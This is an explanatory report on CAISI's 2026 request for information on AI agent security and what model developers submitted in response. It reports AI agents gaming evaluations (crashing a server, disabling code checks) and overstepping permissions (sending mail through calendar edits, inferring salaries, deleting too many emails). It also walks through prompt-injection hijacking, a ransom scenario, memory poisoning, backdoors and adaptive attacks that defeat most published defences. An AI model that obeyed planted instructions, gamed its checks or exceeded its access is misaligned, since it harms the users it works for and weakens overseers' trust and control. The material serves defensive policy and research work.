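# CAISI's 2026 request for information on securing AI agent systems

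## CAISI, requests for information and the security of AI agents

On 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a request for information on the security of AI agents. An AI agent is software built around a generative AI model that can act as well as answer, for instance by sending an email, changing a file or making a payment. CAISI asked how attackers can turn such systems against their users, what developers and buyers can do about it, and how to measure whether a defence works. It accepted comments until 9 March 2026 in public docket NIST-2025-0035. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and contribute to CAISI's research and evaluations.

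### NIST and its AI centre

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, maintains the country's measurement standards. For decades it has also written computer-security guidance that federal agencies and much of private industry use. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company for selling an insecure product or keep an AI model off the market.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion in June 2025 in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), whose full title called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". His reasons were partly political. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would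 continue to operate within NIST. About a year later, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the industry consortium it had founded alongside the old institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets this change as part of the same shift.

Much of CAISI's work is testing models. Under voluntary agreements, developers give CAISI a model before its release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI also works with other parts of NIST on guidelines, and the request is part of that work.

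Federal documents from October 2026 onwards use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires agencies to use the new terms on their websites and in their letters, reports and policy papers. A week earlier, he had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Agencies need not alter older documents, so the January notice keeps its wording.

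The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, names neither NIST nor CAISI. But NIST edited its general page on the subject, now headed *Super intelligence*, the next day. By 12 October Reuters was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in a report that CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The new name's vocabulary clearly comes from the order, but someone chose the name deliberately, since it also puts innovation before standards.

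The order defines "super intelligence" using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. An "SI system" in a NIST paper of late 2026 is therefore the same thing as an "AI system" in January. Philosophers use "superintelligence" differently, for a mind that far outstrips the best humans in nearly every field.

CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026 that ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has stood in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House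 office. Critics fear that this will skew CAISI's findings in industry's favour, while others expect it to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

The same report says the centre no longer publishes its research, which is too broad if "research" includes guidance. In October, the centre, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation, ExecutiveGov reported. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("uplift" is what a system adds to what a person could do without it). Congress had asked a narrower question in August, about the missing public reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

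### What a request for information can do

A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments on it and explain how it dealt with the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency skipped these steps. A request for information (RFI) comes before this process and often does not lead to it. CAISI's January RFI asked questions and did not propose a rule. Nobody has to respond, and CAISI may follow one commenter and ignore the rest, or publish nothing at all, without explaining why.

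An RFI produces a public record of what interested parties chose to tell the government. NIST asked for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations that it could act on. But respondents select themselves, and a vendor has an incentive to describe the threat that its own product stops. Because anyone can read the docket, companies also have a reason to leave out embarrassing incidents and details that would help an attacker. A filing is therefore good evidence of what an organisation wants NIST to write, but much weaker evidence that a defence works, unless the commenter supplies data that others can check.

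The influence of comments is also hard to trace afterwards. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a summary by the American National Standards Institute, lists the uses CAISI had in mind for them: evaluating risks, assessing vulnerabilities, developing measurement methods, drafting technical guidelines, and "other activities" related to agent security. A comment could change a test that CAISI runs privately without affecting any publication. A later guideline may also match what a commenter asked for because both drew on common practice.

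### How voluntary guidance acquires force

Other institutions can make a voluntary NIST document binding. The clearest example is the federal government, which does so for its own agencies and its suppliers. The law requires agencies to protect their systems with controls from a NIST catalogue, and cloud companies that want to sell to them go through FedRAMP, an authorisation programme that uses the same catalogue. The Pentagon's contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to comply with a related NIST publication, SP 800-171.

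Private contracts work in much the same way. A bank may require a software supplier to run a security programme in line with a NIST framework, and a supplier that agrees but fails to do so has broken the contract. After a loss, a claimant's lawyer can argue that a reasonable company would have followed NIST's published advice. A court may treat that advice as evidence of reasonable care but need not treat it as decisive. Some states also reward compliance by statute. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a defence against certain data-breach claims to businesses whose security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's.

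So a sentence such as "a person should approve large payments" can start as advice and become a condition in a tender two years later. This partly explains why companies over which CAISI has no authority would still have their lawyers and engineers work on its questions. Loose drafting also causes problems, because a buyer can easily copy a vague recommendation into a contract, and then neither side can tell whether the supplier has met it.

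### The parts of an agent system

CAISI's notice defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The word "discretionary" excludes a script that pays the same rent on the first of every month, because its actions are fixed. In explaining the notice, FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* contrasts agents with plain chatbots, which contain a model but only generate responses.

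For example, an AI office assistant might read a company's email and have the ability to send payments. When an employee types "Pay this week's invoices," the system runs a loop.

1. The scaffold, the software around the model, puts together a text that contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model reads the text and writes a continuation. This may be a reply to the employee or a request to use a tool, such as opening the latest message from a supplier.
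3. The scaffold carries out that request, using passwords or other credentials that the company has given it, and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

Much of the security problem is in step 3, which puts a stranger's email in the same text as the employer's instructions. The money is also sent in this step. Developers train models to give the email and the instructions different weight, but this learned tendency can fail. A well-built database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data in separate channels, so a customer's name can never run as a command.

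### What can go wrong with the assistant

An attacker could email an invoice that contains a line of white text on a white background. The line says that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account to pay, and tells the assistant not to mention this to the user. The employee never sees the line, but the model reads it and may request the payment, which the scaffold then sends. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the assistant but leaves instructions where it will read them. When the attack succeeds and the attacker steers what the agent does, it is usually called agent hijacking, which CAISI had already studied in its own experiments. The attacker does not steal a password or exploit a programming error, and the bank receives a well-formed order from a genuine account holder.

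Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data, perhaps old correspondence in which clerks always pay a certain supplier without checking, and the model learns to do the same. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The assistant might handle thousands of invoices correctly and redirect only those with a particular reference number. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished model. Screening incoming mail does little against either method, since the trigger can look harmless, and ordinary testing will miss the fault unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

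Specification gaming can happen without an attacker. An assistant told to reduce the number of overdue invoices to zero might move the due dates or pay bills that the company disputes. Both would follow the instruction literally but defeat its purpose. Although this could be considered a quality problem rather than a security one, NIST included it because a model may take actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Including it departs from most security practice, which starts by asking who the adversary is. NIST largely set aside more familiar faults, such as flaws in authentication or memory management, because other software has them too.

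Two older ideas from computer security recur in the discussion of remedies. One is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access that its task needs. The company could let the assistant prepare payments but have a person release them, or let it pay only suppliers already on file, up to $500. The model may still follow the hidden line in the invoice, but the payment to the new account fails. Each restriction makes the assistant less convenient by removing something it could have done unaided. The remaining permissions can also allow some harm, since an assistant that can read the mailbox and send replies can still leak confidential messages.

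Zero trust is the principle that where a request comes from is not a reason to trust it. Under an older style of security, the payment service might accept any order from inside the office network. Under zero trust, it checks who is making each order, on whose behalf, and whether the rules allow the payment. Agents complicate this check. The hijacked assistant presents its own valid credentials, so a service that verifies only who is asking will let the fraud through. The service also has to examine the action and, ideally, confirm whether the employee asked for it.

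### The NIST documents that commenters cite

Commenters usually cite existing NIST publications and argue about how far these apply to agents. "SP" stands for Special Publication, the series in which NIST publishes most of its security guidance.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks across an organisation, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

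The federal requirements described above are based on SP 800-53, a catalogue of hundreds of security and privacy controls, such as access limits and logging. NIST adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system through an "overlay", a selection of controls with notes on how to apply them.

SP 800-218A (2024) adds practices for generative AI to NIST's general guidance on secure software development. These include protecting training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The publication is more relevant to the company that builds the assistant's model than to the office that installs it.

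SP 800-63, NIST's guidelines on digital identity, covers how to verify a person's identity, how that person logs in, and how one organisation can rely on another's check. NIST wrote it with people in mind. The AI office assistant also logs in, but it has no identity documents and acts on someone else's behalf.

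## The January 2026 notice and its questions

The request fills four pages of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. The first half explains what CAISI means by agent security, and the rest is mostly questions.

### Authority, dates and respondents

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is based on two provisions of federal law. Congress added the first in January 2021. As published in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it allows the director of NIST to support research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, including work on how well systems withstand "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". It also lists the documentation of models and of the connections between systems, which CAISI also asks about. The second provision, which NIST reprints among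 its general authorities, is broader and does not mention AI. It allows NIST to compile data, run a national clearinghouse for technical information and help industry improve its products.

CAISI addressed the notice mainly to developers of AI agents, organisations that deploy agents, and computer security researchers, and gave them 60 days to respond. They could reply only through regulations.gov, where NIST would post every relevant comment without redaction, so they could not submit case studies confidentially.

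CAISI first justified the request on economic grounds, arguing that insecure agents are less reliable and less useful, so fewer organisations adopt them and the United States loses a competitive advantage. The notice then turns to critical infrastructure and to catastrophic harm, such as the development of chemical or biological weapons. MeriTalk saw the request as part of the Trump administration's effort to move NIST from evaluating existential risks to developing security practices and measurements. Putting the economic reason first fits that account, but the notice's third class of risk fits it less well because it includes models that pursue "misaligned objectives", a long-standing concern of AI safety researchers.

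### Three classes of risk

The first class is attacks through data, either during training or at "inference time", when the finished model is running. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they control, such as part of the training data. Publishers may distribute a training set as a list of web addresses instead of the material itself, and an attacker can buy some of those addresses and put malicious text there. At inference time, an attacker needs only to change something that the agent will read.

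CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the notice cites, shows what such an attacker might ask an agent to do. In simulated offices and banks, CAISI's testers hid instructions in material that the agent had to read. They tried to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day. The agents often followed these instructions. In the most elaborate attack, the agent was instructed to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then demand a ransom.

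The second class is backdoors intentionally placed in a model. It overlaps with the first, because poisoning training data is one way to plant a backdoor. CAISI does not seem to have settled the boundary, because the announcement NIST released four days after the notice moves data poisoning to the second group, under "insecure models". It is probably more useful to separate the classes by where the buyer has to look for the problem. In the first class, the buyer's model may be sound but read hostile material, whereas in the second the model arrives compromised, perhaps by its supplier.

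Buyers have few ways to check a model for backdoors. Researchers have found backdoors that persist after the buyer trains the model further, according to NIST, and traditional vulnerability scanning does not reliably reveal them. When the U.S. Department of Commerce set out CAISI's duties in 2025, it included evaluating possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in its comment that federal agencies process large numbers of public submissions and contractors' documents, any of which could carry a trigger for such a backdoor (FDD, 2026). An agency that used an AI agent to sort comments on regulations.gov would face this risk.

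The third class concerns models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the standard goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems stay correct, and availability means that people can use them when they need to. The ransom attack would damage all three, and an agent that follows the wording of its instructions but not their intent could cause similar damage by itself.

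CAISI's own tests had already produced some evidence for this. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's logs for cases where a model had passed a test by cheating. One test required the model to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some models overwhelmed the server until it crashed, and the automatic scoring counted this as success. This happened in at least 4.8% of the logs from that test. On a coding benchmark, a few models disabled the checks their code was supposed to pass, but in only about 0.2% of logs.

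A company whose live server crashed this way would have lost availability, but the result is weaker evidence of what the models were trying to do. NIST explains that CAISI counted using a loophole as cheating whether or not the model should have recognized that it wasn't allowed, because the purpose was to find out if the tests were valid, so bad task design is part of the explanation.

### Where the scope line falls

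CAISI limits the request to agent systems "capable of taking actions that affect external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself. An agent with permission to delete files therefore counts even if it never deletes one.

The notice excludes general questions of generative AI security and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It also excludes chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a model to help it answer, unless the system acts autonomously. CAISI would still accept material on any of these topics if it bore directly on the security of agents.

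A program that answers questions about holidays by searching a company's staff handbook is a RAG system and falls outside the request. It would fall inside if the company let it decide when to book leave in the payroll system. In both versions, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, which NIST considers the source of many attacks on language models. A malicious sentence in the handbook could make either version give an employee a wrong answer, and could also lead the second to corrupt the payroll records.

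The exclusion for cyberattacks separates cases that may look alike to the victim. A criminal who tells his own agent to break into a hospital is misusing an agent, which NIST covers in a separate draft, AI 800-1. The notice does cover a criminal who sends the hospital's scheduling agent a message with hidden instructions and gets it to release patient records. The patients suffer the same loss in both cases, but the defences differ because the hospital can restrict what its own agent may do but not the criminal's.

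A harder case is a research agent whose only tool opens web pages. A hostile page could tell the agent to visit an address that contains the user's confidential text, and the attacker's server would permanently record that text in its log, even though the agent had only read pages. That arguably meets CAISI's test, although a commenter could reasonably have disagreed. The test fits damage to integrity and availability better than a loss of confidentiality, because a thief can copy a secret without altering anything. Some commenters thought the overall scope was too narrow.

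### The 24 questions

CAISI grouped its questions under five topics: threats, security practices, assessment, deployment environments, and wider policy and research issues. It also invited other relevant information. Respondents could skip questions, and CAISI listed nine that those with limited time should prioritize.

| Question | Subject | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Threats unique to agents, compared with traditional software | Yes |
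| 1(b) | How threats vary with the model, scaffold, tools, hosting and use | |
| 1(c) | Whether security problems hold back adoption | |
| 1(d) | How threats have changed and may change | Yes |
| 1(e) | Threats unique to systems of several agents | |
| 2(a) | Controls and other practices, and their maturity | Yes |
| 2(b) | How the effectiveness of controls varies | |
| 2(c) | How controls must adapt to future agents and threats | |
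| 2(d) | Patching and updating agents | |
| 2(e) | Relevant cybersecurity guidelines, their adoption and their limits | Yes |
| 3(a) | Finding threats in development and incidents after deployment | Yes |
| 3(b) | Assessing one particular agent system | Yes |
| 3(c) | Information that upstream developers could pass on | |
| 3(d) | Security documentation for users | |
| 4(a) | Constraining an agent's access to its environment | Yes |
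| 4(b) | Modifying environments and undoing unwanted actions | Yes |
| 4(c) | Managing interactions with people, machines and other agents | |
| 4(d) | Monitoring environments for threats | Yes |
| 4(e) | Agents on the open internet and the volume of their traffic | |
| 5(a) | Tools and guidance for rapid adoption of security practices | |
| 5(b) | Where government collaboration is most urgent | |
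| 5(c) | Research priorities | |
| 5(d) | Other countries' approaches | |
| 5(e) | Lessons from fields outside AI and cybersecurity | |

**Threats.** The word "unique" makes 1(a) and 1(e) hard to answer. Commenters have to separate what is new about agents from faults that any badly run computer system might have, and then identify what is new about several agents working together. A hijacked agent might pass the attacker's instructions to a second agent, which treats them as a legitimate request. In 1(b) CAISI also distinguishes internal from external deployment, so the inquiry covers agents that a company uses on its own premises as well as those it sells.

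**Security practices.** CAISI mentions least privilege, zero trust and "instruction hierarchy", which means getting a model to rank the developer's instructions above text from less trusted sources. It also mentions design patterns that use trusted models, but doesn't explain them. In one such pattern, a model that never sees outside text decides which actions to take.

CAISI did not know how far anyone could rely on these defences, so it asks in 2(a) how mature the methods are "in research and in practice". It asks the same about methods of assessment and monitoring and about dealings with outside parties. A defence may work in a paper's experiments and still fail in an office where staff need the agent to read thousands of unpredictable emails.

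CAISI divides the possible controls into those in the model, those in the wider agent system and those that depend on human oversight. The division is loose. For example, CAISI puts network permissions under human oversight, although a firewall can enforce them with nobody watching. Commenters who wanted fixed rules outside the model could therefore have placed their proposal in either of the last two categories.

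Question 2(d), on patching, reflects the difficulty of repairing an agent. A programmer can often fix a conventional bug by changing a few lines of code. But if a new form of prompt injection works on a model, the developer may have to retrain the model, which can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. The agent's builder then has to check whether the agent's tools and instructions still work with the new version.

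In question 3(b), CAISI notes that not every threat applies to every agent and asks how to assess a particular agent. A score for the underlying model provides only part of that assessment. Two companies may use the same model, one to search for train times and the other to pay invoices, and the same successful prompt injection would cost them very different amounts. CAISI's hijacking experiments had also found that success rates differed widely between malicious tasks, so even an average for one agent can conceal the attack that matters most. An assessor would need to know the agent's tools and permissions, and what content strangers can expose it to.

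The assessor would also need information from other companies. The firm that sells an agent often did not train its model, and in 3(c) CAISI asks what documentation the model's developer should supply. A list of attacks that still succeed would help the firm decide which permissions to withhold, but it would also help an attacker. CAISI shows at least as much concern about this danger as about secrecy. Two of its three follow-up questions ask which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities if made mandatory or public, and how the parties could keep such information secure. The third is about the difference between open and closed models.

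**Deployment environments.** CAISI defines an agent's environment as the places where its actions take effect. After asking how to restrict access to them, it asks in 4(b) about "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions. This follows from the scope test, since persistent changes are the ones someone may need to reverse. The three terms cover different remedies. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot unsend an email that a customer has read. It may be able to offset a mistaken payment with a refund if the recipient cooperates.

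CAISI asks about single actions and about sequences of actions, which are harder to undo. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and pays an invoice using them on Wednesday, restoring the original details does not recover the payment.

In 4(c), CAISI lists what an agent may deal with, including websites, machinery, login systems, other agents and people who never chose to use it. Machinery matters most for safety. CIO Dive warned against giving poorly secured agents wide latitude in critical infrastructure, where networks sometimes control industrial equipment. CAISI mentions login systems only briefly and never directly asks how to give an agent a distinct identity or prove whom it represents, although many filings later discussed this.

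Question 4(d) covers the legal and privacy problems of monitoring as well as the technical ones. To detect the invoice fraud described earlier, a company would probably have to record what its assistant reads, including employees' correspondence. Several commenters described monitoring as essential but underdeveloped, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's roundup of the filings.

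In question 4(e), CAISI asks whether people already deploy agents widely on the open internet, and how anyone could track the volume of their traffic over time. So in January 2026 CAISI was still looking for a way to measure agent traffic. Counting agents is difficult because an agent may use an ordinary browser on its user's computer, with the user's own login, and so look like a human visitor to the website. Agents that identify themselves are easier to count, but malicious ones have no reason to do so.

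The last topic, policy and research, is the most open-ended. CAISI asks what would speed up the adoption of security practices, where government could help most and which research deserves priority. It also asks about the benefits and drawbacks of other countries' approaches. In question 5(e), CAISI asks about practices from fields outside AI and cybersecurity but gives no examples. A bank's rule that two people must approve a large transfer might qualify.

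### What the nine priorities reveal

Two of the nine priorities are about threats (1(a) and 1(d)), two about security practices (2(a) and 2(e)), two about assessment (3(a) and 3(b)) and three about deployment environments (4(a), 4(b) and 4(d)). None comes from the fifth topic. CAISI preferred to hear from busy engineers about threats, controls and tests rather than international policy or the proper role of government. That is sensible for a small technical office that has to write guidelines and run evaluations. The extra question on deployment environments suggests that CAISI did not expect better models alone to solve the problem.

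The absence of 1(c), on barriers to adoption, is odder because much of the case for the request depends on adoption. CAISI may have thought the answer obvious. Its *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) did report wide agreement that security concerns are a barrier.

The priorities include three of the gaps in CAISI's knowledge: the maturity of controls, the assessment of a particular agent, and the reversal of unwanted actions. They leave out disclosure by upstream developers and the tracking of agent traffic. Few respondents could measure traffic, so omitting it is easy to defend. Omitting disclosure is a weaker choice because it separates questions 3(b) and 3(c). A company that buys its model cannot say much about the security of its own agent until the developer tells it which attacks still work.

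## What the model developers submitted

Amazon (comment 0532), Anthropic (0460), Google (0316), Microsoft (0399) and OpenAI (0504) all build large AI models and responded to the notice. Their comments are among the more than 80 substantive ones in the Technology Policy Institute's index of the docket. The companies train the models and attack them in their own laboratories, so they have evidence few other commenters could supply. They also sell agents, or the cloud services on which other companies run them.

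OpenAI answered all nine of CAISI's priority questions, plus three others on multi-agent systems, government collaboration and research. Google concentrated on threats and security practices, while Microsoft and Amazon covered all five topics. Anthropic answered four of the nine priority questions. It skipped the topic of assessment, although its main request to government, made under the policy questions, was for better measurement.

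### What counts as an agent and what can go wrong

Anthropic (2026) defines agents as AI systems that choose and take actions on a user's behalf, using outside tools and services. CAISI had defined an agent system by its parts, but the two definitions cover much the same products. Anthropic thinks the lack of a settled definition is partly healthy, since companies are still trying very different designs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, summarised Amazon's filing in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which puts more weight on speed because an agent can complete a harmful series of actions before anyone can stop it.

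Anthropic first discusses the threat of a working agent that does harm without an attacker and while staying within its permissions. An agent without access to email might find that it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, might work out colleagues' salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. In a third example, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a particular person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only that person's emails from last month.

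These cases belong to CAISI's third class of risk but fit it awkwardly, since the agent that inferred the salaries never opened a forbidden file. For this reason, Anthropic and Microsoft want NIST to revise its definition of a security incident. Anthropic also says that such failures are neither conventional bugs nor user errors, a description that serves its interests as the model's developer. A customer who lost years of a colleague's messages could reasonably reply that a good product would have asked what the request meant.

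Anthropic then discusses attacks, starting with indirect prompt injection. Its second concern is that an agent's memory could be poisoned. Many agents save notes for later use, so an office assistant that reads a hostile document might record that a supplier has changed banks and act on the note weeks later. By then, any software that screens incoming documents will already have cleared the original. An agent can also save a wrong guess as a fact and later rely on it. The third concern is compromised tools. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what it does after a customer has approved it, and the tool's output goes straight into the text that the model reads.

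Anthropic drew this list from its own research and from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, not from incidents it had observed. In March 2026 it thought most criminals could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents. It expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable data.

All five companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which filed separately. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) puts "rogue action" first, meaning unintended or harmful behaviour, and describes prompt injection, a core cause of it, as "currently unsolved". Its other main concerns are leaks of sensitive data, corrupted models and unsafe configuration. It reports some progress on corrupted models, citing a method Microsoft published in February for detecting backdoors in models whose weights are public. OpenAI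 had also said that prompt injection may never be "solved" for browser agents such as its own Atlas, according to the headline of a December 2025 CyberScoop article cited in FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

Amazon treats most threats to agents as familiar ones that agents make worse. One is the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority, such as an assistant that pays a fraudulent invoice. Computer scientists have used the term since the 1980s. Amazon concludes that agents do not require a new security paradigm, whereas Google Cloud has written that they do. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Google's approach also keeps the conventional controls.

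### How far to rely on the model

Anthropic describes an agent as four layers: the model, the tools, the scaffold (which it calls the harness) and the environment the agent runs in. Most security testing focuses on the model. Anthropic argues that the scaffold and the environment matter more, because the same successful prompt injection does little harm in a sealed workspace but a great deal on a machine that holds the company's passwords. It still wants defences at every layer, because each layer catches different failures.

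Amazon relies less on the model. AWS describes language models as "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". It therefore starts with fixed controls outside the model and adds AI-based screening as a supplement, though it expects that specialised agents might one day take over some of this work from fixed rules.

Google had published its position before the notice appeared. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) recommend combining fixed controls with "reasoning-based defenses", which use AI models to judge what an agent reads or plans to do. Their three principles are that an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, that its powers must be limited, and that people must be able to observe its actions and plans. The Frontier Model Forum recommended the same combination of defenses to CAISI in nearly the same words and linked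 to Google's paper.

### Defences inside the model

Anthropic says it defends against prompt injection by combining reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, with classifiers and requests for the user's permission.

1. Engineers create practice tasks in which the material that the agent must read contains planted instructions, such as an email telling it to forward confidential files.
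2. The model attempts each task many times.
3. A scoring program rewards attempts that complete the user's task and ignore the planted instruction.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely, and the engineers repeat the process with new attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum links to another training method, SecAlign. It gives a model pairs of answers to the same text containing an attacker's instructions, and trains the model to prefer the answer that follows the user over the one that follows the attacker. With both methods, the model learns a tendency from examples, so an attacker can look for wording that the examples did not cover.

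This training follows a general rule called instruction hierarchy, which CAISI named in its notice. OpenAI researchers described a version in 2024. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text from third parties, such as web pages and tool output. The scaffold labels each piece of text by its source, and training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking source when two conflict. If a web page contains the sentence "email me your files", the model should treat it as page content and continue the user's task.

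Real requests can make the ranking hard to apply. An employee who says "do what Maria asks in her email" deliberately gives a third party's text some of the employee's own authority, and the model has to infer how much. Maria's request to book a room is presumably covered, but a line at the bottom of her email about new bank details may not be.

Hostile text can also gain trust as it moves through a system. An agent may give little weight to a false claim when it first reads it on a web page, but more once it has saved the claim in its own notes. Anthropic sees a similar problem when one agent reports to another. The agent in charge is likely to trust a subordinate's report more than a raw web page, so an attacker who controls the subordinate gains influence. According to Anthropic, nobody has an established way to verify what agents pass to each other. Several agents can be safer than one,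 though, if the agent that reads untrusted material is isolated from those that can act.

A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that scores text for signs of an attack. One classifier may screen an email before it reaches the agent, and another may check what the agent is about to write or do. Anthropic also uses classifiers that examine the activations of the agent's model, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, for patterns that accompany an attack. When a score passes a threshold, the system can block the action or ask the user.

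Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of which contain an attack. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day, ten times the number of real attacks, and staff will soon tire of checking them.

Anthropic answers the question about how mature its methods are by citing its published research on training and classifiers. The classifier papers are about jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, such as by getting it to explain how to build a weapon. They are weaker evidence for the security of agents than they seem, because classifiers can learn to recognise forbidden subjects, but some attacks don't involve any. For example, a fraudulent invoice sent to an assistant that pays suppliers can look like an ordinary request.

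### When the attacker adapts

Two policy institutes, the Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued against relying on these defences. According to the Technology Policy Institute, both cite adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time. This description matches *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

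The inventors of a defence often test it against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let attackers study the defence and revise their attacks after seeing the results. They used several automated search methods and also recruited more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes. They tested 12 published defences, including special wording in the model's instructions, training against attacks, and classifiers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the inventors of most had originally reported rates near zero. The human attackers did even better than the automated methods.

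The Frontier Model Forum linked to SecAlign and to Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, as examples of the defences that developers are working on. Nasr and colleagues had bypassed Prompt Guard and a later version of SecAlign five months earlier. The Forum did not claim that either defence was sufficient, but it did not tell CAISI about those results.

The 90% figure counts the test cases in which an attacker eventually found something that worked, after many attempts and with feedback from the target. It therefore doesn't show how likely a single malicious email is to work. Few real attackers can make hundreds of attempts on a company's assistant and see the results without anyone noticing. The researchers also mostly tested defences one at a time, while a company can combine several.

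The figure also covers two different problems, since some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mostly addresses jailbreaks. It argues that restrictions on a model's behaviour cannot keep powerful hacking capabilities from the wrong users, and that access should depend on who the user is. Restricting access in this way would do little against prompt injection, for example when an honest employee's assistant reads an invoice containing malicious instructions.

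Anthropic's results for a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, are more mixed. It published them in February 2026, a month before its filing, in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. An adaptive automated attacker never succeeded in a set of coding tasks, even with 200 attempts at each. The attacker did much better when the model operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. With extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of the scenarios. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

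If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost always succeed within 200 attempts. The attacker still failed in about a fifth of the scenarios, which suggests that the model consistently resisted attacks in some scenarios and was persistently vulnerable in others. A buyer would want to know which kind of scenario its own tasks resemble. The results support Anthropic's statement to CAISI that no model will ever be perfectly robust. But Anthropic left them out of its comment, even though CAISI had asked how mature its defences were and these were among the best numbers available.

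### People as a safeguard

A person might catch a mistake that the model makes. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. In Anthropic's research on how people use its agents, Claude stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns on the hardest work, more than double its rate on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may not stop at the right moments. The figure also describes ordinary use, whereas a successful prompt injection may leave the model confident that it is doing what the user wants, and so less likely to ask.

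Anthropic's products can also present a plan before acting and warn the user before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database. Anthropic calls the results of its tests of these warnings "meaningful but incomplete". A model often cannot tell whether an action is important, because that depends on facts about the company that the model lacks.

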